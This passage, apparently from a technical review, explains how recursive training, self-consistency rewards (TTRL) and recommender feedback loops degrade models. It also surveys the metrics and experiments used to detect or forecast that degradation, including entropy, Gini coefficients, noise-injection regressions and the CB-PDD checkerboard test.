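The study's diversity score is the entropy of a document's word frequencies divided by the maximum entropy possible with *W* different words. The formula is −Σ *q* ln *q* / ln *W*, where *q* is each word's share of the document. With the three sources combined, the score fell by 7.5 percent over ten steps. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, fell by 23 percent of its starting value. The control model's entropy did not decline, and its accuracy fell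 much less.

The small fall in entropy understates the damage. By step five, the model continued one Wikipedia passage by repeating "The church is a" until the end. Such a loop uses four words equally often, so on its own it gets the maximum score of 1, although its type-token ratio over 64 words is only 0.06. The score still falls somewhat because each document includes its human-written prompt, and the loop makes word frequencies across the whole document less even. The score is also calculated for each document separately and then averaged, so a thousand nearly identical documents would score well if each used varied words.

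Gambetta and colleagues therefore also examined the model's next-token probabilities after 1,000 unseen prompts, which stayed the same throughout and so formed an anchor set. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens were. For *m* tokens, it equals ΣΣ|*q*ᵢ − *q*ₖ| / (2*m*Σ*q*ᵢ), which is zero when all are equally likely and 0.99 when one of 100 has all the probability. They also measured the share of prompts for which a single token had a probability above 99 percent. Both measures rose over the ten steps in every scenario with generated text.

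The speed of the change varied with the kind of text. The preprint of *Learning by Surprise* (2024) reports that by step five, the most likely token had a probability above 90 percent for more than half of the Wikipedia prompts, while for scientific abstracts the share was still below half at step ten. Entropy fell most on Wikipedia, by 8.7 percent, but accuracy fell most on news, by 16.3 percent. On abstracts, entropy fell by 4.7 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent. An entropy threshold set on one kind of text would therefore correspond to a different loss of accuracy on another.

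These runs discarded all earlier data at each step, the assumption Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. The signs may take longer to appear when generated data makes up less of the training data. Shabgahi and colleagues added fresh human-written text at every stage and could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

### A rare class that grows while its core disappears

A rare class can keep its share of the outputs and still lose its most typical members. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) demonstrate this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing and accessories. They trained an image generator on an unlabeled mixture of 80 percent T-shirts and 20 percent bags, and used a fixed classifier to define two sets. The region contains every image the classifier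 labels as a bag. The core contains those whose bag score is at least the median for correctly classified real bags, which is about half of the bags, or 10 percent of all images.

In each of six rounds, the generator trained on 72 new real images and 56 images generated by the previous model. Before reusing the generated images, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the compressed codes that the generator turns into images. After six rounds, over a fifth of the images still counted as bags, but the core had fallen to 57.4 percent of its original share. Without the noise, the core fell only to 81.9 percent.

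In an average round, noise raised the number of bags among the 56 generated images from about 12 to 13. There are many T-shirts, so the small fraction that noise pushed across the classifier's boundary outnumbered the bags that left. But noise cut the number of typical bags from 3.6 to 1.6, because they form a small, dense cluster and noise mostly pushes images out of it. The 72 real images contributed about seven more typical bags, so the next model's training set had fewer than nine, compared with nearly 13 in an all-real set.

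An operator who monitored only the share of bags would have concluded that the class was safe. The noise did raise the Fréchet distance, which compares the overall distributions of generated and real images, from 12.3 to 20.5. The increase would have shown that something was wrong, but not that typical bags were disappearing.

### Forecasting the loss from single rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict how often the core would fail, meaning that its share after six rounds would be below half the original. Measuring this directly for many combinations of settings would take tens of thousands of training runs, so they ran a few short pilot chains and used the saved outputs to assemble training sets with different numbers of rare examples. They trained a new model once on each set and recorded how often it produced region and core examples, with and without noise.

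Let *r* be the share of rare examples in real data, *g* their share in the model's clean outputs and *g*′ their share after noise. The next training set contains fixed numbers of real, clean generated and noisy generated examples, *m*, *c* and *u*, so its number of rare examples is exactly the sum of three independent binomial draws, Bin(*m*, *r*) + Bin(*c*, *g*) + Bin(*u*, *g*′). This sum and the single-round results give a matrix *P* of the probabilities of moving from one count of rare examples to another. If *P* is the same in every round, the six-round risk is μ*P*⁶*h*, where μ is the starting distribution of counts and *h* gives the probability that a model fails when its training set has a given count.

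Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the chains that tested them. The table shows the results for bags. The last column comes from a simpler forecast that assumes each model reproduces the shares in its training set, as in the lynx example.

| Real images out of 128 | Noise | Chains that failed | Forecast | Forecast by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
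| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The average error was 3.1 percentage points for the full forecast and 10.8 for the copying forecast. The copying forecast underestimated the risk every time, so resampling arithmetic alone is too optimistic for this generator. The full forecast's practical advantage is less clear, because both forecasts fell on the correct side of the 20 percent risk limit in all four settings. Average core retention can also mislead. In the third row it was 57.4 percent, above the limit for failure, yet more than a third of the chains failed.

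Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten kinds of generator that produce points in a plane. For nine of them, the average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points, compared with 9.5 to 23.5 for forecasts that ignored how noise changes what the model learns. The risk depended on how the noise was distributed as well as on its amount. For one diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, moderate noise on every generated point made the core fail in 26 percent of chains. Noise twice as large on a quarter of the points, which has the same overall variance, made it fail in 52 percent.

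The forecast was inaccurate for standard DDIM, a diffusion-model sampling method that adds no new randomness while removing noise, with an average error of 16.4 points. Outliers accumulated from round to round until they made up 47 percent of the outputs on the rare side, so a model in round six no longer responded to its training data as predicted from the single-round tests. Stopping sampling early reduced outliers to 12.5 percent and the forecast error to 4.9 points.

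A drop in the core's share of the rare region revealed this failure before the last round. Between rounds three and five, that share fell by 18 percent under standard DDIM and by between 2 and 7 percent for the other nine generators. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for this ratio after seeing DDIM fail, then tested them on five new generators. They classified four as stable and could not decide on the fifth. All five had errors below 6 points, but only two of those four met every accuracy criterion. The ratio seems able to detect gross drift, and an operator could compute it for any rare class with a usable definition of its core.

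The forecasts apply only to the kind of noise used in the single-round tests. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the third row of the table from noise-free tests, they got a risk of 8.8 percent instead of 35.4 percent. The image experiment with noise also covers only one pair of classes and very small training sets, in which the experimenters knew exactly how many examples were real.

### Screening text before training

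Operators who train on text from the web usually lack that knowledge. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for detecting machine-made text in a collection before anyone trains on it. The score combines three statistics: the variety of words, how steeply n-gram frequencies drop toward the rare end, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Generated text should have less variety, a steeper drop and less disagreement between the models.

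The score is the Mahalanobis distance √((*f* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*f* − μ)), where *f* holds the three statistics for the collection being tested, and μ and Σ are their means and covariances in text known to be human-written. If the statistics were uncorrelated and each lay two standard deviations from its mean, the score would be √12, or about 3.5. Including the covariances keeps correlated statistics from being counted twice.

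In the main test, on 36 small collections, word variety alone tracked the true share of artificial text better than the combined score of which it is the simplest component, with rank correlations of 0.969 and 0.930. Myakala and colleagues wrote the artificial text by hand from repetitive templates, which favors a count of different words. The combined score might do better than word variety on fluent generated text. In a smaller run of 12 collections, the tail statistic was the weakest of the three, with a correlation of 0.552.

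The false alarm rate depended heavily on how Myakala and colleagues set the threshold. They aimed for a rate of 5 percent, but when they took the threshold from the same 15 documents used to fit the score, 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples triggered an alarm. When they estimated the threshold from 100 separate clean documents, the rate was between 4.4 and 6.7 percent in all six domains. However, most of these supposedly human samples came from templates, and the clinical notes had unusually high word variety because they were short and full of different numbers.

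Myakala and colleagues planned to test text from one to five generations of retraining but did not do so. Their results therefore concern machine-made text in general and do not show that the score rises as a loop continues. A high share of machine-made text also did not necessarily do harm. A small model trained on a collection that was 70 percent machine-made still recalled all eight planted facts in one version of the test and seven in the other. Removing the 75 percent of the collection with the highest scores reduced these counts to six and five, because it also deleted documents that contained the facts.

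## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

TTRL rewards a language model for matching its own most common answer. It repeats the loop of sampling, voting and updating within a single training run, so drift can develop over a few hundred updates.

### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose that 16 samples for the earlier question, whose right answer is 15, contain nine "12"s, five "15"s and two other numbers. Each "12" earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. GRPO, a common update rule, subtracts the group's mean reward (0.56) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.50). Each "12" then counts as +0.88 and every other answer as −1.13, so the update penalizes the five correct answers as much as the two other numbers.

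He and colleagues show that a fully optimized update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Real updates stop short of the optimum. Suppose each round doubles the odds of "12" and leaves the other answers in the same proportions to one another.

| Round | Share of "12" (average reward) | Share of "15" (accuracy) |
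|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% |
| 1 | 72% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
| 3 | 91% | 6% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

If "15" had received the nine votes and "12" the five, the reward column would be the same but accuracy would rise from 56 to 98 percent, so the reward curve does not show which case occurred.

In practice, an answer that starts with a small share of a model's samples can take over almost completely. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model was trained separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer started with between 7 and 15 percent of the samples and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. For all four problems, the most common answer stayed the same throughout training.

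Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions 16 times, and the majority answer to each question gets nine votes. The majority is right on 70 questions. On the other 30, the right answer gets five votes. Five rounds of training that each double the odds of the majority answer raise overall accuracy from 49 to 69 percent, close to the share of questions with a right majority. If accuracy is instead far below 70 percent after those rounds, this sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, because some majorities must have changed from right to wrong.

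The majority answer can also improve during training. After TTRL on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.9 percent on them, compared with 37.3 percent for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the model before TTRL.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems.

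| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

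The last three failures follow from the formulas. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred, so the probability reward favors short answers. An average doesn't penalize length, but padding an answer with predictable phrases raises it. Answer length and repetition are useful extra signs if the operator knows which reward is in use.

With majority voting, accuracy on the competition problems at first matched or exceeded that of a run trained on true answers, but later fell while the majority reward kept rising. Token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, fell faster than in the run with true answers. He et al. varied four training settings, and nearly every configuration eventually degraded. The most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

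Taking more samples per question made training fail sooner. It failed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass with eight or fewer. More samples make the vote a more reliable estimate of what the model prefers, but they also strengthen the push toward it. One pass takes only about 265 steps, so this result shows that fewer samples delay failure but not whether they prevent it.

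The number of questions also affected stability. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, but training on 512 or more failed. He et al. also trained the model on 32 questions for which nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet accuracy on the competition problems had improved. Someone who checked accuracy only on the training questions would have stopped the run despite this improvement.

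### Timing the failure

He and colleagues also propose a measure of when a run fails, the Model Collapse Step. It is the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose reward matches the one an answer key would give. In the 16-sample example, only the two stray answers get the right reward, so reward accuracy starts at 12.5 percent. It falls to 0.7 percent by round five.

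Seven models were tested with settings that speed up failure, and the step at which each failed was compared with how much it gained from ordinary training on true answers. Models that lasted longer gained more, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. However, three models failed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups.

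The Model Collapse Step may help a developer choose a model to train, but it comes too late to serve as an alarm, because almost every rewarded answer is wrong when reward accuracy is below 1 percent. He et al. list the measure as needing no true answers, but their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the true one, so calculating it requires labels.

### How one bias spreads to every question

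A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can start to give the same answer to different questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem and so earns the majority reward each time. Sharpening the answers to each question separately doesn't explain this kind of collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes it to parameters that affect all questions at once, such as an output bias toward one answer.

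Ding's model has *N* yes-or-no questions. The lean toward "yes" on question *i* is *z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*, where *u*ᵢ is specific to that question, *v* is a bias shared by all questions, and λ sets the strength of that bias. With three samples per question and a simple update rule, the average push on the lean is *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of "yes". The push raises the lean when *p* is above one half and lowers it when *p* is below one half.

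Suppose a model leans toward "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the other half, with 62 percent probability on its preferred answer to each. The questions' pushes on the common bias cancel. If sampling noise then shifts every question slightly toward "yes", the probability of the preferred answer rises to 65 percent on the "yes" questions and falls to 60 percent on the "no" questions. The pushes are now 0.067 toward "yes" and 0.047 toward "no", so the bias grows. If the questions start at 88 percent instead, the same shift produces pushes of 0.076 toward "yes" and 0.084 toward "no", so the bias shrinks. The switch from growing to shrinking happens at a starting probability of about 79 percent.

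A shared bias therefore has to grow before the questions become decided. Each *u*ᵢ changes only when its own question comes up, while *v* changes with every question. In a larger training set, each question takes longer to pass 79 percent, which gives the bias more time. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)])

Here δ is the size of the initial noise, *F*(*a*) is the push at the starting lean *a*, and *F*\* is the largest possible push. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and questions starting at 62 percent, the transition came at about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its starting level below that number, but above it accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent while the reward approached 1.

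On any one question, a growing shared bias looks like ordinary sharpening, so the spread of answers across questions is worth watching. To detect the bias, Ding takes the model's preferred answer to each question and computes the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no". The difference is 0 when the answers are balanced and 1 when they are all the same. Ding counts a run as collapsed above 0.5, which means more than 75 percent of the questions have the same preferred answer.

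Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network had to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed which answer the network favored, so any shared bias canceled out. None of that version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to the same design, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

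### Forecasting collapse from the initial network

Ding also tried to forecast collapse before training started, by measuring how strongly an update on one question changed the initial network's answers to others and using those values in the simple model. A randomly chosen run that collapsed had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen stable run about 87 percent of the time.

The theory's yes-or-no forecasts matched the majority outcome in 71 percent of the 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have matched 73 percent. The average predicted risk was 46 percent, but 71 percent of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Such errors occur partly because training changes how questions influence each other. A low forecast from the initial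 network is therefore not a good reason to stop monitoring.

### Why an entropy bonus can hide the problem

One remedy is to reward a balanced mix of answers. Ding added a bonus proportional to the entropy of the answers pooled across a batch, rather than the entropy of each prediction. The theory predicts that a bonus weight above 0.5 suppresses the shared bias.

Seven of eight Transformer runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more did. Accuracy still fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The networks became confident and gave a balanced mix of answers, but the answers had little to do with the digit sums.

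Ding attributes this to the other ways an update can move many answers at once. For example, an update might push the answers to half of the questions toward "yes" and the rest toward "no", according to an irrelevant feature of the input. The bonus does not oppose this pattern, because the mix of answers stays balanced. Once the bonus suppresses the common bias, the strongest of these other patterns grows instead. Answer spread then looks normal throughout the failure, so it is a poor warning sign for a model trained to keep its answers spread out.

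### Exploration and temperature

Another approach is to keep the language model producing several different answers to the same question. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a model of training on one question, where collapse means that one answer gets nearly all the probability. They find that raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, changes how fast collapse happens but not whether it happens.

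Experiments with majority voting by He and colleagues fit this result. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer than 0.6 or 0.8, but peak accuracy was somewhat lower. In Ding's Transformer, however, higher temperatures made collapse more common. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs at a temperature of 1 and in 38 of 42 at a temperature of 3, because its answers were less certain at the higher temperature, which gave the shared bias more time to grow. An operator therefore can't rely on a higher temperature to prevent collapse.

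Hwang and Hwang instead add a bonus for rare answers, −*c* ln(*n*/*G*), where *n* of the *G* samples share the answer and *c* sets the size of the bonus. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets a reward of 1 + *c* ln(8/7), and the eighth gets *c* ln 8. The eighth gets more when *c* ln 7 exceeds 1, so *c* must be above 0.51. This threshold is two to three times higher if the developer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, because that division has already magnified the majority reward.

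They tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The following results exclude problems on which the model's samples nearly all agreed at the start. Without the bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the remaining problems ended with at least 95 percent of samples giving the same answer. Adding the bonus before the division, at *c* = 0.6, reduced that share to at most 2 percent. When the same bonus was added after the division, the share was between 62 and 77 percent.

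The bonus that prevented this collapse also limited the gain in average single-answer accuracy, which rose from 35 percent before training to 37 percent with the bonus and 48 percent without it. But after training with the bonus, 71 percent of problems had at least one right answer among 32 samples, compared with only 56 percent without it. Whether the run without the bonus counts as a failure depends on whether the operator needs one good answer or a varied set to choose from. A bonus that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. In Hwang and Hwang's single-question model, it leaves the order of the answers' probabilities unchanged.

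### Which signs to watch

The table ranks the signs from most to least informative about a model's errors.

| Sign | What it needs | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus labeled accuracy | True answers for a sample of questions | As wrong majorities strengthen or right ones flip |
| Answer spread across questions | Comparable answers to many questions | As a shared bias flips answers |
| Majority share | Several answers per question | From the start, in good and bad runs |
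| Token entropy | Next-token probabilities | From the start, in good and bad runs |

The gap between reward and labeled accuracy directly measures how much of the self-agreement is wrong, but it can widen in a successful run. In the earlier example with 100 questions, accuracy rises from 49 to 69 percent while the gap grows from 7.5 to 29 points, because the model also becomes more certain of its 30 wrong majorities. The operator should also track the share of majority answers that are right. That share stays at 70 percent in the example, and a fall would show that more majority answers had become wrong.

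Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this share does fall in failing runs. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, using majority answers as pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels' accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Training became stable when they excluded the wrong pseudo-labels, which suggests those labels caused the failure.

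The same labels can also improve training, though some help more than others. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between two lists of GRPO values for a group of answers, one based on an answer key and the other on the majority vote. In the 16-sample example, the distance is 7.5. It would be 4 if all seven minority answers were also wrong, and zero if the majority were right. A method that predicted this distance and obtained true answers for 20 percent of the questions outperformed TTRL. Because the method picks questions the model is likely to get wrong, accuracy on those questions isn't a fair estimate of overall accuracy.

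Answer spread is the best sign that needs no labels for individual questions. For questions with numerical answers, the operator can track how often the most common majority answer appears across an anchor set. Suppose the set has 200 problems and no number is the right answer to more than eight of them. If the model's majority answer is "2" on 40 problems, at least 32 of those answers are wrong. The measure misses errors that leave the mix of answers unchanged. Accuracy also usually falls at the same moment an answer flips, so spread works better as a substitute for labels than as a forecast.

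Majority share and token entropy mainly show that the model is becoming more decided, which is what it is rewarded for. In Hwang and Hwang's test, most of the undecided questions ended with one dominant answer even as single-answer accuracy rose by 13 points. High starting entropy is not a reliable sign of safety either. Among the Qwen and Llama models He and colleagues compared, the base versions started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but failed sooner.

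## Drift that runs through people, and tests of whether the system caused it

People choose mostly from what a video recommender shows them, and the next version of the model learns from the log of those choices. The recommender's errors therefore affect the data used to train its successor, which learns little about videos the site didn't display.

An anchor set can still show that the model has changed. But the operator can't use it to determine whether people would have changed their habits anyway, so they still don't know whether there is a feedback loop to break.

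### Measuring what the site displays

Catalog coverage is the share of items that appear in at least one person's recommendations during a period. The Gini coefficient of exposure, the same measure of inequality that Gambetta and colleagues applied to next-token probabilities, shows how unevenly the site divides its displays among the items. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, calculate it for consumption by ranking the *n* items from least to most popular, and the same formula works for displays:

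G = Σ(2*r*ᵢ − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the count for item *i* and *r*ᵢ is its rank. Suppose a site has five videos and displays them 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 times. Coverage is 100 percent and G is 0.20. If the counts later become 0, 0, 10, 20 and 70, coverage falls to 60 percent and G rises to 0.64. With counts of 1, 1, 10, 20 and 68, G is almost as high, at 0.61, but coverage is 100 percent, because a video counts as covered after a single display.

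Neither number describes any one person's feed, so the operator can also apply the entropy formula to each user separately, with *p* as the share of their feed that goes to each item or category. A feed split evenly between cooking and football has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) also tracks the similarity between people's feeds using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten with five items in common score 5/15, or 0.33. The index can show feeds becoming more alike when each person's entropy does not. Suppose one person sees only cooking videos and another sees only football. If the site starts to show both of them the same half-and-half mix, each person's entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, but the two feeds become identical.

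### Simulated loops

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on its rank in the recommendations and an imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The researchers compared ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences. When they trained an ordinary recommender only once, similar users made slightly more similar choices than under the ideal one, but the difference later disappeared. When they retrained it every round, users' choices kept becoming more alike, with no corresponding gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four ordinary methods they tried. Since preferences were fixed, the excess similarity must have come from the recommendations.

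Two of those methods made users about equally similar but differed in how unevenly consumption was spread across items, so overlap and the Gini coefficient are not interchangeable.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users chose films from their recommendations, and their choices were added to the training data. Under all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the recommendations covered fewer films.

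A formula in the same paper shows why the log changes slowly. If the log holds *D* ratings and users add *K* ratings of recommended films, whose average popularity exceeds the log's by θ, the log's average rises by *K*θ/(*D* + *K*). With a million ratings, 6,000 new ones and a gap of 500 ratings per film, the average rises by only about 3 ratings per film. The displays show the full gap of 500 immediately, so an operator should measure popularity there rather than in the log.

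The mix of genres in users' profiles also moved away from its starting point, more so for women, who made up 28 percent of users, than for men. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in recorded taste, not in what people actually like. Their simulated users never found a film on their own, which makes the loop stronger than on a site where people can search.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who take a recommendation with probability η and otherwise choose for themselves. The simulation uses Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and retrains the recommenders periodically. Within each run, individuals' consumption became less varied over time, for every recommender and in both datasets. Yet at the end of the runs, people who took more recommendations tended to have more varied consumption. Comparing people who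 rely more and less on recommendations at a single point in time can therefore suggest the opposite of the trend.

### Why a narrowing feed does not show its cause

In the same simulations, η mainly affected the initial variety of people's consumption and had little effect on its decline. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the simulated people choose without a recommender. They pick from a set in which 40 percent of items are popular overall, 40 percent come from the person's own history and only 20 percent are new to them, so habit could narrow their choices.

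People's tastes can also narrow on their own. If a viewer's feed goes from half football to 90 percent football, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 whether the recommender pushed football or the viewer joined a team. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that changes with different causes can look the same in the observed data. In their simulated streams, different kinds of cause left different patterns, so the pattern may offer a clue to the cause. But if nobody recorded the factor behind a change, passive observation may not be enough to identify it.

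*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the data performative drift if the model's predictions cause it, and intrinsic drift if anything else does. Performative drift does not always reinforce an error. For example, Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model whose high-risk predictions prompt follow-up care, which prevents the predicted readmissions.

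*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) explains how a loop can also sustain an error while all the exposure measures stay flat. If a recommender underrates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows them that subject, so they have little opportunity to prove it wrong.

Luo and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on a live short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its overall use by 2.18 percent, relative to the control group. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from the responses that these users liked celebrity videos, so it kept showing them related ones. The loop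 corrected a wrong estimate of what people would watch, although the result was the opposite of the campaign's goal.

Because the platform chose the users at random, the boost very likely caused the increase. The evidence that the recommender's learning made the increase last is less direct, since it comes from later changes in what the platform showed and how users responded. New viewing habits may also have helped the increase last. The control group still used the recommender, without the boost, so the experiment measures how the loop responded to one boost rather than the recommender's total effect.

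### Adding noise to predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, use much smaller pushes. For each item, the system computes its prediction *ŷ*, draws a random number ν, and publishes *ŷ* + ν. In the next period, the operator checks whether the items with higher noise now have higher predictions. Since ν is random, it can affect later predictions only through the published ones, so any systematic link is feedback. Its strength is the slope of a regression:

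β̂ = Cov(*ŷ*next, ν) / Var(ν)

In Hardt's watch-time model, retraining replaces a prediction *f* with *s* + β*f*, and this slope estimates β, which determines whether an error shrinks or grows at each retraining. Suppose the site adds 0.1 minutes to the predictions for half the videos and subtracts 0.1 minutes from the rest. If β is 0.5, the next predictions for the two groups will differ by 0.1 minutes on average, and dividing by the original difference of 0.2 gives 0.5. The test works even after the predictions have settled and match the log perfectly.

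The standard error of β̂ is σ/(σν√*n*), where σ is the spread of the next predictions, σν is the spread of the noise and *n* is the number of items. With σ = 2, σν = 0.1 and 100,000 items, it is 0.063. The current predictions usually account for much of the spread, and the operator can subtract that part first. If the remainder has a spread of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.016. Halving it would take twice the noise or four times as many items. More noise also makes the published predictions worse, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out.

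Wager and colleagues tried the method on historical logs from a classifier used in a search engine. The company was about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and wanted early warning of any harmful loop. The researchers created the feedback themselves by altering the data according to about six rules over five simulated periods. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback adds to what the prediction would otherwise have been. This result supports the statistical method, but the feedback it detected was artificial, not a real loop in live service.

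The regression compares items with one another, so it misses feedback that moves all predictions equally. For example, if recommendations made everyone watch more of everything, the slope could still be zero. Small noise also tests only small changes. If a site puts videos on its front page when their score exceeds 0.9, noise of 0.01 will never raise a video's score from 0.5 to above 0.9, so the test cannot show how being on the front page would affect that video. A regression on only the next period also misses feedback that takes longer than one period to appear.

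### The checkerboard test

Gower-Winter and colleagues' test, CB-PDD, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to sort new listings into crafts and electronics. Sellers whose listings are put in the right category sell more, so they post more listings of the same kind.

The operator chooses one feature, such as price, and divides its range into cells, here cheap and expensive. For the first 1,000 listings, the system labels everything cheap as crafts and everything expensive as electronics. It swaps the labels for the next 1,000 and keeps alternating. In each trial of 1,000, the operator compares the first 100 listings with the last 100 and records how the shares of correctly and incorrectly labeled listings have changed.

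If the labels influence sellers, cheap crafts become more common while the system labels them correctly and less common after the swap. A Christmas rush brings in more electronics regardless of the labels. After 100 trials, a statistical test compares the changes under correct labels with those under incorrect labels, and a p-value below 0.01 triggers an alarm.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 100,000 cases drawn from clusters of similar cases. Each cluster started with a weight between 0 and 1 that determined how often its cases appeared. A correct prediction raised the cluster's weight by a fixed amount (the feedback strength) in a self-fulfilling loop and lowered it in a self-defeating loop. The table shows how often the alarm fired in two of their experiments.

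| Feedback strength | Self-fulfilling, one class only | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 94% |

The test detects strong feedback well, but at a feedback strength of 0.0001 it does no better than with no feedback. Across the experiments, it raised false alarms in 0 to 20 percent of streams. The paper describes this rate as low, but a p-value threshold of 0.01 should produce false alarms in only about 1 percent of tests. An operator would have to measure the actual rate before relying on the alarm.

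False alarms also remained infrequent under intrinsic drift, when the clusters jumped to random positions or moved gradually. But jumps that came more often than the label swaps made real feedback much harder to detect. Gradual change can cause a false alarm if a group of cases crosses from one cell to another during a trial. For instance, inflation might push many crafts from cheap to expensive, and the change would register as an effect of the labels.

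For comparison, they ran two ordinary drift detectors alongside a simple classifier that created its own feedback. ADWIN, which monitors the input features, detected all but the weakest feedback and outperformed CB-PDD, but it cannot distinguish feedback from other changes. DDM, which monitors the error rate, never detected the feedback reliably, because feedback can make a model's predictions more accurate.

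CB-PDD's checkerboard deliberately mislabels about half the listings it handles over each pair of trials, and Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be infeasible or unethical. An operator can't avoid the problem by giving the checkerboard only a little of the traffic, because detection becomes unreliable. When the simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, the detection rate fell from 100 to 58 percent, and when it handled half, the rate was 4 percent. The classifier quickly pushed the stream into a stable state, leaving little further change to detect. CB-PDD may therefore miss a loop that has already settled, though added noise could still reveal it.

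The test also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 percent of transactions were fraudulent, so it may not work for rare classes. Even the experiments on real datasets used artificial feedback, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset with confirmed performative drift.

### Withholding the system from some people

An operator can also turn off recommendations for a random group of users. Suppose the entropy of what people watch falls from 2.0 to 1.6 among users with recommendations, and from 2.0 to 1.8 among those without. About half of the decline would then have happened without the recommendations.

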